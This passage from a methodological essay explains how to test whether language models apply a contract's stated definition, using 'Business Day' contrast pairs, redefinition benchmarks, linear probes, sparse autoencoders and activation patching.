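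The sceptic can still reply that experimenters also examine only finitely many runs. A model may use one mechanism on a one-page contract and another on a contract of two hundred pages, and failing to find a response to the date does not prove that there is none. Knowing the mechanism also does not settle which rule the model was meant to follow. If the model's answer sometimes falls on a Sunday, it could be following Definition A badly or some other rule perfectly, and we need the contract to choose between these descriptions. A tester can deal with most of these problems by stating in advance the range of cases the claim covers and choosing questions from across that range. For instance, the claim might cover definitions that exclude a single day, notices on any day of the week and contracts of up to ten pages.

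## Writing questions that separate the definition from its rivals

Well-chosen questions can rule out many explanations of a correct answer before anyone looks inside the model. A tester should first write down what each plausible explanation predicts. In the Business Day contract, where the notice arrives on a Friday, a model could apply the definition, use the ordinary meaning and skip the whole weekend, follow a pattern in which payment always falls the day after the notice, or copy the day that the definition names.

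| Process behind the answer | Definition A (any day except Sunday) | Definition B (any day except Saturday) |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the definition | Saturday | Sunday |
| Ordinary meaning | Monday | Monday |
| "Next day" pattern | Saturday | Saturday |
| Copying the day named in the definition | Sunday | Saturday |

The question under A can't separate the definition from the "next day" pattern, because both lead to "Saturday". The question under B is also not enough on its own. Only one row of the table leads to "Sunday", but a model could also reach that answer through a habit that the table leaves out, such as counting two days from the notice or a general bias towards that word. Asking both questions rules out all such habits, because a process that ignores the definition gives the same answer both times, apart from random variation, whereas the correct answers differ.

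The pair does not rule out shortcuts that use the definition's words without their meaning. A model could always answer with the weekend day that the definition does not mention, which gives the correct answers, Saturday under A and Sunday under B. Moving the notice from Friday to Saturday exposes this shortcut, because payment is then due on Monday under A and Sunday under B, while the shortcut still gives Saturday and Sunday. Both questions are needed with a Saturday notice, since the ordinary meaning also gives Monday under A and the "next day" pattern also gives Sunday under B. Of the processes considered so far, only applying the definition answers both correctly.

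A model should therefore pass a pair only if it gets both answers right. If it guessed among Saturday, Sunday and Monday, it would get a single question right a third of the time but both right only a ninth. The wrong answers are also worth recording, because a model that answers "Monday" twice has a different fault from one that copies the excluded day.

### Building the pairs

The two versions should be identical except for the definition. If the tester also rewrites the payment clause, a different answer may be due to the rewriting.

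The two definitions should also have the same number of tokens. "Sunday" and "Saturday" are often one token each, but this depends on the model, so the tester has to check. If one definition is a token longer, every later word shifts by one position, and a position-by-position comparison of the model's activations will compare different words.

One-token answers let the tester compare the model's scores for the rival days directly, but the model may spread its probability over several spellings of each answer. In an experiment on redefined words, *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) added up the probabilities of four forms of each answer, with and without an initial capital and with and without a space in front. It counted only the first token of each form. That method would fail for a model that splits both "Saturday" and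 "Sunday" after the "S", because the two answers would begin with the same token.

With L = logit(Saturday) − logit(Sunday), the effect of changing the definition is

E = L_A − L_B.

A constant preference for Saturday adds the same amount to L_A and L_B, so it cancels out of E. Suppose it contributes 2 to L under either definition, while the definition contributes +1 under A and −1 under B. Then L_A is 3, L_B is 1 and E is 2. The definition influences the model, but the model still ranks Saturday above Sunday under both definitions. Copying the excluded day would make E negative. A tester should report both E and the share of pairs in which both answers are right, because either figure alone can mislead.

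The tester then varies everything that should not affect whether the model applies the definition, such as the term itself (which can become "Settlement Day"), the parties' names and the day the notice arrives. The definition can exclude a weekday, so that the model can't rely on shortcuts based on weekends. If a notice arrives on Tuesday, payment is due on Thursday when Wednesday does not count and on Wednesday when Thursday does not count. The tester should put the definition before the payment clause in some pairs and after it in others, and keep the results for each position separate, because the position changes where in the text the model has to combine the two. Some pairs should also have the same correct answer under both definitions. For example, a notice that arrives on Wednesday makes payment due on Thursday under both definitions A and B, so a model that changes its answer is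 reacting to the change of wording and not to its consequences.

Variety matters more than the number of questions. Goworek and Dubossarsky made 870 ordered pairs from 30 words and acknowledge that these are not 870 independent cases. Similarly, a thousand questions about "Business Day" would provide little evidence about how a model applies other terms.

### Withheld, swapped and invented terms

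Pairs are more informative when the tester adds three other conditions. In one, the tester deletes the definition, and the model should then answer "Monday", based on the ordinary meaning. If it answers "Saturday" even without the definition, then answering "Saturday" under A is no evidence that it used the definition.

In the swapped condition, two terms in the same contract exchange definitions. One version defines "Business Day" as any day except Sunday and "Settlement Day" as any day except Saturday, and the other version reverses this. Both versions contain the same words, so the presence of "Sunday" cannot explain a change in the answer. The model has to connect each term with the right definition. The tester should also vary which term comes first, or a model could pass by always using the first definition.

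*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) applied this idea to the programming language Python. A line of code swapped the names of two built-in functions, `len` and `print`, so correct code had to use `print` to measure length and `len` to display text. Models preferred the usual code, which was now wrong, and larger models did worse than smaller ones.

The remaining condition keeps the definition but replaces "Business Day" with an invented word, so that payment is due on "the next Velk". "Velk" has no ordinary meaning to compete with the definition. If a model handles "Velk" correctly but fails with "Business Day", the ordinary meaning of "Business Day" is probably interfering.

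An invented word can still be easy to guess, because the sentence around it gives clues. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested models on recent Korean coinages. For words that appeared after a model's training data ended, 13 proprietary models produced a correct definition 11.1% of the time from the word alone and 31.2% of the time after one example sentence. Even for words they could not define, models chose the right word out of four to fill a gap in a sentence 85.9% of the time. Real coinages often contain recognisable parts, so "Velk" should be harder to guess, but the result is still a good reason to let models answer in their own words. If a test does offer options, they should include the answer each rival process would produce.

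### Redefinition tests since 2023

Redefine was an early large test of whether models follow a stated meaning. Xudong Shen submitted it to a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the possible answers. The task has 1,244 such items, and people who checked a sample agreed with all the answers in it. In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in more than half it did no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and so less on the prompt.

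Redefine tests whether a model uses the stated meaning instead of the ordinary one, but its π item does not show whether the model applied the definition or copied from it, because the correct answer, 4, is also the first character of the new value. Asking whether π is greater than 500 would be better, because neither "yes" nor "no" appears in the definition. A second version could redefine π as 527, which would change the correct answer from "no" to "yes".

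*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) later tested models by giving new values to well-known physical constants and units of measure. Larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. The prompting method and answer format affected the results, but neither stopped models from returning to memorised values.

The strongest current models no longer fit this pattern. Wu and Xiao tested three recent models on the 1,244 Redefine items. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Terra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% and 95.0% of them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both OpenAI models gave the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so their high scores do not come from a general preference for the unusual answer. The scores could still come partly from copying, and because the items have been public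 since 2023, some may have been in the models' training data. DeepSeek's lower score also shows that testers cannot assume that every recent model has this ability.

### When the definition is missing

Wu and Xiao mostly study models that cannot see the definition. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote four-option questions about three types of term. Without the definitions, two models made the following shares of errors.

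| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worst on familiar words with new meanings, even though invented words are much rarer. A familiar word suggests a definite wrong answer, as "Business Day" suggests Monday. Guessing would produce 75% errors, but GPT-6 Astra got only 12.7% of the invented-word questions wrong when the definitions were withheld. The questions must have given away much of the meaning, so a correct answer to one of them is weak evidence that a model used a definition. Testing without the definitions is the only way to detect this problem.

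Repeating a question does not reliably expose these errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly, and on 93 of those 229 it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. A majority vote over the ten answers corrected only 38% of the errors. For redefined common words, the model's stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance.

Wu and Xiao also compared the real definition with a placebo, an explanation of the term that the model wrote without seeing the source. Accuracy was 69.9% with no explanation, 70.8% with the model's own and 96.6% with the real definition. With its own explanation, the model corrected 86 errors but got 79 previously correct answers wrong. So the gain came from the definition's content, since adding an explanation alone did little. A contract test could include a similar placebo, such as an ordinary definition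 of "Business Day" of the same length.

Part of this gain could still come from matching words. Wu and Xiao wrote a simple rule that picks the option sharing the most words with an explanation of the term. On the 456 synthetic questions where they tried it, using explanations that a model had drafted from the source, the rule alone found the keyed answer 68.6% of the time. But on questions where the rule singled out no option for any of the explanations, including the real definition, the real definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, so word matching does not account for the whole improvement. Such a rule is easy to run, and a good question should lead it to the wrong answer. In the Business Day pair, it would choose the excluded day and get both questions wrong.

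### Definitions in real contracts

Definitions helped less with real contracts. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 questions about contracts in CUAD, and adding the contract's own definition raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definition, the model corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Wu and Xiao oversampled hard questions by taking 300 from each of five difficulty bands, even though the hardest band was by far the smallest.

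On another 671 CUAD questions, which Wu and Xiao constructed differently, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. Both sets came from the same collection of contracts, so the gap between them suggests that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that models fail to apply contract definitions half the time when it matters. A definition may also depend on other parts of the contract. One of Wu and Xiao's questions depended on an exhibit that the parties had redacted, so no model could have answered it from the definition.

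The answer keys are the main weakness of the study. Models drafted both the questions and the keys, and no person has checked most of them. In a screening of 20 questions per source, two other models agreed with the key on 18 synthetic questions but on only 13 contract questions. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions from all the sources, mostly ones the two models had disagreed about. The researcher supported 10 of the keys, judged 14 questions invalid or lacking enough evidence in the source, and classed 3 as borderline. One key treated a removal as mandatory although the contract only permitted it.

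The reviewed questions were mostly suspect ones, so 14 out of 27 is not an estimate of the overall defect rate. But even a modest rate would matter for the errors that remained after the model saw the definition, because a model that applied the definition correctly would be marked wrong if the key was wrong. When Wu and Xiao had a model classify the 157 remaining errors, it attributed 53 to the ordinary meaning and 39 to defective questions. They do not claim that these labels identify the real causes. The comparison with the placebo is more reliable because it uses the same keys throughout and concerns the synthetic questions, whose keys did better in the screening.

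Agreement between models would not show that their answer is correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. The models may share a misreading, or the answer key may be wrong. For the Business Day pairs, a few lines of code can calculate the right answer for every combination of excluded day and notice day. For real contracts, a lawyer should check the answer under both versions of the definition before any model is tested.

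### When later text pulls against a definition

A contract uses its defined terms long after defining them, and later uses can weaken a definition's effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky showed this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They told it to interpret one word as another, then gave it a sentence to complete. For example, they redefined "letter" to mean "mouse" and used the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across all their word pairs, the redefinition raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the word whose meaning it took ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

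They then put one more sentence between the redefinition and the question. Without a redefinition, the added sentence changed the probabilities only slightly. After one, its effect depended on how it used the word:

- When "letter" meant "mouse", "The letter eats crumbs" left the redefinition's effect almost unchanged.
- With the same redefinition, "The mouse eats crumbs" reversed the effect, and "mouse" became the likelier completion again.
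- When "mouse" meant "letter", "The letter eats crumbs" also reversed the effect.
- With that redefinition, "The mouse eats crumbs" weakened the effect without reversing it.

The pattern held under four other wordings of the instruction, which Goworek and Dubossarsky tried on 56 of the pairs.

The reversals don't clearly show a failure to apply a definition, because a model told to read "letter" as "mouse" can still call a mouse a mouse. The instruction told the model only how to interpret a word, but the task required it to produce one, a mismatch that Goworek and Dubossarsky recognise. The Business Day question avoids this mismatch by asking for a date that follows from the definition, which a model can't work out merely by choosing between two words.

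The study also covers only one fairly old model, and its results don't show what happened inside the model. The model may have revised the meaning of the word, or the added sentence may simply have made one of the sentence's own words more likely to appear again. Goworek and Dubossarsky say that separating these explanations requires analyzing the model's internals.

Their results still affect how a tester should write a contract test. The text between the definition and the question must be the same in both versions and should not use the term in its ordinary sense. A tester can add such a use in a separate condition, for example a clause saying that the office closes at weekends because they are not business days. The clause needs its own condition because it makes the right answer less certain. A lawyer might treat it as a drafting slip or as evidence of what the parties meant. Prompts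 whose solved examples contradict an instruction raise a related problem.

### Swapped and altered label definitions

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues swapped definitions more systematically in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025). One of their tasks gives a model two sentences and asks whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The prompt defines the three labels, and they tried all six ways of matching labels to definitions. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random answers. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct matching and averaged 0.74 over the five wrong ones.

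The scores count the original labels as correct even when the definitions are swapped, so a model that fully applied the swapped definitions should do very badly. If the labels were equally common, a model that applied them perfectly would score 0 on the three wrong matchings that leave one label in place and −0.5 on the two that move all three, for an average of −0.2. A model that applied them as accurately as GPT-4 applies the original definitions would average about −0.17. GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, about a tenth of that expected drop. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude at one point that models generally give priority to the stated definitions, but on this task GPT-4 seems mostly to have kept the ordinary meanings.

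GPT-4 responded more to swapped definitions when it sorted posts about mental health into four types of well-being, where its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17. The definitions may have had more influence because labels such as "intellectual and vocational" have a less settled ordinary meaning. However, the lower score could also mean that the swapped definitions disrupted the model's sorting without being applied. To tell whether the model applied them, one would have to count how often it chose the label that the swapped definition required.

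Mohammadi and colleagues also altered definitions by degrees. Their "slightly incorrect" definition of entailment required the second sentence to be possibly true, given the first, instead of necessarily true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the correct and the altered definition. The model may not have applied the change, but the altered definition also overlaps with "neutral", which already covers sentences that might be true, so many questions have two defensible answers. A changed definition is useful in a test only if each question has exactly one right answer, as with "any day except Saturday".

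GPT-4 declined to answer the entailment questions when the definitions were plainly incorrect, apparently because it detected the conflict. A contract test should count such refusals separately, because they suggest that the model registered the odd definition, which a model that simply answers "Monday" may not have done. The study's models date from 2023 and 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems, but its method of trying every matching is still useful.

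### What a perfect result would establish

Suppose a model gets every Business Day pair right, with every notice day, several terms and both positions of the definition. Suppose it also answers "Monday" when the definition is missing, follows the swapped definitions and handles "Velk" as well as "Business Day". Since only the definition changed within each pair, it must have caused the change in the answers. These results would rule out the ordinary meaning, the "next day" pattern and copying as general explanations. Someone who only needs to know whether the model responds correctly to simple definitions of this kind could reasonably stop testing there.

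A model that passes 300 independent pairs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1% on pairs of that kind. Its failure rate could be much higher on longer contracts or more complicated definitions.

The score would also leave open how the model gets from the definition to the answer. There are only 49 combinations of excluded day and notice day, so a model could have learned each answer separately. Such a model would go straight from "Sunday" in the definition and "Friday" in the notice to "Saturday". Another model might first form an internal state representing that Sunday does not count, then use it to step through the calendar. Both would pass every pair, but only the second would be likely to answer correctly when the contract also excludes the first Monday of the month or asks for the third Business Day after the notice. More questions could test those extensions,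 but finding out whether the model forms such a state, and whether its answer depends on it, would require examining its activations.

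## Reading the definition in the model's activations

A probe is the usual tool for finding an internal state that tracks which day the definition excludes. It is a small classifier, like the one that recovered the Othello board, and training it leaves the model unchanged.

### Training a probe for the excluded day

A linear probe takes the activation h at one token and one layer, multiplies each number in it by a weight, and adds up the results:

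s = w·h + b.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the score s is high for contracts labeled 1 and low for contracts labeled 0. In the Business Day test, the label can be 1 if the definition excludes Sunday and 0 if it excludes another day. The tester knows the labels from writing the contracts. Six more probes cover the other days.

How much a probe's success shows depends on the token at which the activation is read. At the word "Sunday" in the definition, a probe could succeed just by recognising the word. The last token of "Business Day" in the payment clause is a better place to read, because the phrase is the same whatever its definition, and any information there about the excluded day must have come from earlier text. The definition therefore has to come before the clause, and the day of the notice should come after it, as in "Payment is due on the next Business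 Day after the notice. The notice arrived on Friday." The model has not yet reached "Friday" when it processes "Business Day", so the activation there cannot contain the finished answer. The activation at the last token before the answer can contain it, and a tester who reads there has to vary the notice day so that the same definition leads to several answers.

Information may be readable at some layers and not at others, so the tester trains a separate probe for each layer. The tester then chooses the best layer using one set of contracts and scores it on a different set, because the best of forty layers on a single set will look good partly by luck.

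The probe should be scored on terms that do not appear in its training data. Real contracts rarely give "Business Day" an odd meaning, so a probe trained and scored on the same terms could recognise the term and predict its usual definition. Splitting the data by sentence would not prevent this. Each term should also occur equally often with each excluded day, and both halves of a contrast pair should be in the same set.

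A probe's accuracy on its training contracts means almost nothing. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels on 4,000 examples, even random ones. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that chance correlations are likely in vectors of this size. They recommend scoring a probe on data that differ from its training data in ways that matter for the task.

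The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three contracts that exclude Sunday, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that do not. It orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the number of positives or on the threshold for classifying a contract as positive, so a probe with a perfect AUC can still classify every new contract as positive if its threshold is too low.

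### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the step that turns a model's final vector into logits and applies it to the vectors at earlier layers. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens is applied to the layer-20 activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. In a contract test, the lens could rank "Monday" first at a middle layer and "Saturday" first at a later one, which would suggest that the ordinary meaning and the definition compete.

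The lens is less useful for finding the definition itself. If it shows "Sunday" at the payment clause, the activations may encode that Sunday does not count, that it does, or only that the word occurred. Lincroft and colleagues also caution that information a model uses may never appear among the top-ranked words.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

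h ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, with almost all zᵢ equal to zero.

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and zᵢ is its strength at that token. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet is one example. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can find only what someone has defined and labelled in advance. An SAE learns its features without labels, so it may find a state nobody thought to look for. A tester can also use an SAE to check whether a piece of information is concentrated in one or two features.

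*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several problems with SAEs: duplicated features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. An invented definition may also have no feature of its own, since an SAE learns patterns that recur in its training text. "Sunday is not a Business Day in this contract" might be spread over features for Sunday, exclusion and business hours.

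### Twenty-six legal factors

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) is the closest study to a probe for contract definitions. Zhang and Ashley looked for legal concepts in three open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. The concepts were the 26 factors of CATO, an older system for reasoning about trade-secret cases. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. For example, F19 is that the plaintiff took no security measures, F16 is that someone could have learned the information by reverse engineering, and F25 is that the defendant did so.

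Real cases contain several factors, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor. Two other models checked the labels. The final set had 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217. The researchers then averaged each passage's activations over all its tokens except the first, at layers about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model. They trained a linear probe for each factor on about half the passages.

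The best layer's AUC on the other half was between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model. Zhang and Ashley chose that layer using the same test passages, but this can hardly have affected the result, because there were only three layers to choose from and the scores were so high.

They also tried classifiers that saw only a few SAE features. At the middle layer, the average AUC over the 26 factors was:

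| Input to the classifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| One selected feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five selected features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Even the weakest single feature, for F14 (the defendant used restricted materials) in Qwen3-1.7B, reached 0.861 at its best layer.

These numbers do not show that the models represent legal concepts. Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier on TF-IDF features instead of activations. TF-IDF counts the words and adjacent word pairs in a passage and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. This classifier's AUC was also close to perfect, and their sample passages for F19 show why. Two of them contain the same sentence about specifications kept on a shared drive "with no access controls". A classifier that has learned this phrase can identify the factor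 without representing what a security measure is. Zhang and Ashley accept that their probes do not separate a factor from the wording that expresses it. Averaging activations over the whole passage makes the separation harder, because the average includes the activations at the words that identify the factor.

A classifier can also have a high AUC and still fail on the distinctions that matter most. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for F16 is also the best for F25, where its AUC is 0.951. It may respond to any talk of reverse engineering, whether or not anyone did it. The test set has about 135 passages per factor, so F16 passages make up only about 3.5% of the negative examples for F25. A classifier that could not tell the two apart, but ranked everything else perfectly, would still have an AUC of about 0.98. The full-activation probes scored higher than that, so they must have distinguished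 F16 from F25, though perhaps by their wording. The single feature scored lower and may not have distinguished them. Most of the negative examples for a contract probe should therefore be near misses, such as a definition that excludes Saturday, rather than contracts with no definition.

### Controls for wording and memorisation

Every probe result should come with the score of a word-count classifier trained and tested on the same contracts as the probe. On the plain Business Day pair, this classifier would classify every contract correctly, since one version contains "except Sunday" and the other "except Saturday".

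The swapped condition, in which "Business Day" and "Settlement Day" exchange definitions, removes that advantage. Word pairs can still reveal the answer, because the word right before "Settlement" is "Sunday" in one version and "Saturday" in the other. Adding a fixed sentence after each definition, such as "This definition applies throughout", prevents this and lowers the word-count classifier's AUC to exactly 0.5.

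If each term comes first in half of these contracts, an activation might separately encode which term came first and which day came first. Neither fact alone determines which day "Business Day" excludes, and a linear probe that adds them up still scores 0.5. The linear probe can succeed only if the model has already connected the term with the day. A probe with hidden layers could make that connection itself, which is a good reason to use a linear one.

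A tester can also check this with paraphrase, by training the probe on definitions of the form "any day except Sunday" and scoring it on definitions that list the days that count. "Monday to Saturday" excludes Sunday without naming it, while "Sunday to Friday" names Sunday and excludes Saturday. A probe that tracks the content should still score near 1, but one that only detects a trace of the word "Sunday" will rank the contracts backwards and score near 0.

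A probe may also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. The paper tested probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task could owe much more to memorising.

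For contracts, the control should assign random days to something that recurs in both the training and test sets, such as the parties' names or the layout of the contract. If it assigns them to the defined terms instead, and the test terms are new, no probe can predict their labels, so the control will score at chance however much the probe can memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict success or failure from a model's intermediate states, and they could have done so merely by identifying a state's position and predicting the success rate there. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

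*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best strategy for a random-tag task is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor stand-in for a task about language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control score depends partly on the model's activations and not only on the probe. This is a reason to add a random-weight copy of the model as a further baseline. Attention in such a copy still mixes earlier tokens into later ones, so a trace of "Sunday" may well reach the payment clause. Only a score clearly above the copy's is therefore evidence of what the model learned in training.

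### New meanings beside old ones

If a probe passes all these checks, the model represents the definition's content, but it may still answer from habit. Two studies of meanings set entirely by the prompt show how much a model's use of a meaning can differ from its representation of it.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long walk across it, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. The model had to continue with a valid neighbour. Nothing in the ordinary meaning of "apple" says which words lie next to it, so the model could learn this only from the prompt. The researchers averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. After enough text, the averages at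 layer 26 formed a recognisable picture of the grid. To measure this, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j,

which falls as neighbours' activations grow more alike. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply.

In a variant directly relevant to "Business Day", Park and colleagues put the seven days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. At layer 21, the two strongest components still showed the ordinary order, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order. Finding a term's ordinary meaning at full strength with a probe is therefore not evidence that the model is failing to apply the contract's definition, because one activation can contain both meanings and the weaker one can determine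 the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether the model uses the picture of the grid. When Park and colleagues shifted a word's activation to another word's place along two components, the model's top prediction on a ring of unrelated words suited the new place 61% of the time, against 20% without the shift. They describe the causal role as real but incomplete. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply in ICLR Blogposts, argues that the picture is a by-product. Induction heads can solve the task by predicting a word that followed the current one earlier in the walk, since any such word is a valid neighbour. Other heads copy each token's predecessor into it, which blends neighbours together. Sixteen random vectors also form a grid once each has the average of its neighbours added to it. Disabling 32 induction heads reduced accuracy from about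 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained. Disabling 32 random heads left accuracy near 0.85.

The reply makes a strong case that the grid is not enough to produce the right answers. It does not prove that the grid contributes nothing, since disabling the heads that copy the previous token eliminated the grid and most of the accuracy. It also does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear when those heads are active from the start.

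### Encoded meanings that models fail to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models the same kind of walk and asked them to use it in a task. They call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and another open-weight model, OLMo-2-13B, and first confirmed that the models' activations came to mirror the layout.

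One experiment placed the walk either in the model's own half-written reply or in the user's message, followed by a few formatting tokens before the reply. The models reliably continued the walk when it was in their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, even though their activations mirrored the layout at least as well in the second case.

Another experiment followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", that mapped each word to another. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid they were right about 40% of the time, both for one step and for two. For one step, that is only slightly better than picking any word seen next to the given one, which would be right 33.3% of the time. For two steps that shortcut always fails, so 40% suggests that the models made some use of the layout. The researchers' phrase "largely inert"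 is still fair, since it allows for some use.

Some of the models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates outright, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the models encoded the layout while reading the walk, but that it was less distinct in the activations over the examples, where the models needed it. For a contract, this is a strong reason to probe the activations at the payment clause as well as at the definition.

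Models that write out their reasoning did somewhat better. On the rule task, some of the four models tested (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models) handled words arranged in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when given the coordinates. All four models have newer successors, so the results show a failure in 2025 models. Because the models are closed, the results don't show whether an inert representation caused that failure.

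These experiments show that a model can encode a meaning well enough for a tester to measure it and still answer as if it were not there. They are not grounds for predicting that models will fail to use definitions, because a contract definition is stated explicitly, like the coordinates, and does not have to be inferred from hundreds of words of examples.

### What a probe result permits one to say

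With the controls in place, a positive result supports the claim that one can read from the activation at this token and layer which day the definition excludes, for new terms and for the wordings tested. Without the word-count baseline and the paraphrases, it supports only the claim that one can read which words the definition contains. Neither result shows that the model uses this information to answer. Sharkey and colleagues advise using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a model matter, then confirming them with experiments that change those parts.

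A positive result also helps locate the error when the model answers wrongly. If the probe detects "Sunday excluded" at the payment clause but the model still answers "Monday", the definition reached the clause and the error came later. If the probe can't detect the definition there, that suggests an earlier step failed.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because a probe can fail even when the model has the information. The model may store the information at another token and retrieve it only when it is about to answer, so that the activations at "Business Day" in the payment clause never contain it. The probe's training set may have been too small. Or the model may encode the information in a form that a linear probe cannot separate according to the labels. For example, if a model stored the excluded day only as a point on a circle, in the order of the week, a linear probe could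 separate any single day from the rest but could not separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four.

If a probe fails to find the excluded day at a given token, a tester can make that result more informative by showing that the same kind of probe finds something else there that the model must have registered, such as the parties' names. The tester can then conclude that the excluded day is not linearly readable at that token. If the model gets every contrast pair right, negative results at every token and layer would point to a problem with the probe rather than the model, because information about the definition has to reach the last token in some form, even if only as the finished answer.

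## Testing whether the definition causes the answer

To learn whether the model uses the information a probe finds, a tester has to change that information and see whether the answer changes. The main technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated it on a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They replaced one activation in that run with the layer-20 activation at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The model then answered "Paris", although the prompt still named the Colosseum.

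### Copying an activation between two contracts

For the Business Day contract, with its notice on a Friday, the test takes three runs:

1. The tester runs the contract with Definition A ("any day except Sunday") and records the model's score for each day.
2. The tester runs the contract with Definition B ("any day except Saturday") and saves the activations.
3. The tester runs contract A again, overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from B, and lets the model finish.

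The text in the patched run still excludes Sunday. If the model's answer nevertheless shifts from "Saturday" towards "Sunday", the copied activation must contain something that differs between the two contracts and affects the answer.

An activation also contains a lot of information that the contracts share, such as the language of the text and the fact that the question asks for a day. Copying an activation from a closely matched prompt preserves this information, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, usually prefer copying to ablation. If a tester set the activation to zero instead, a wrong answer might only mean that the model had lost the information that the question asks for a day.

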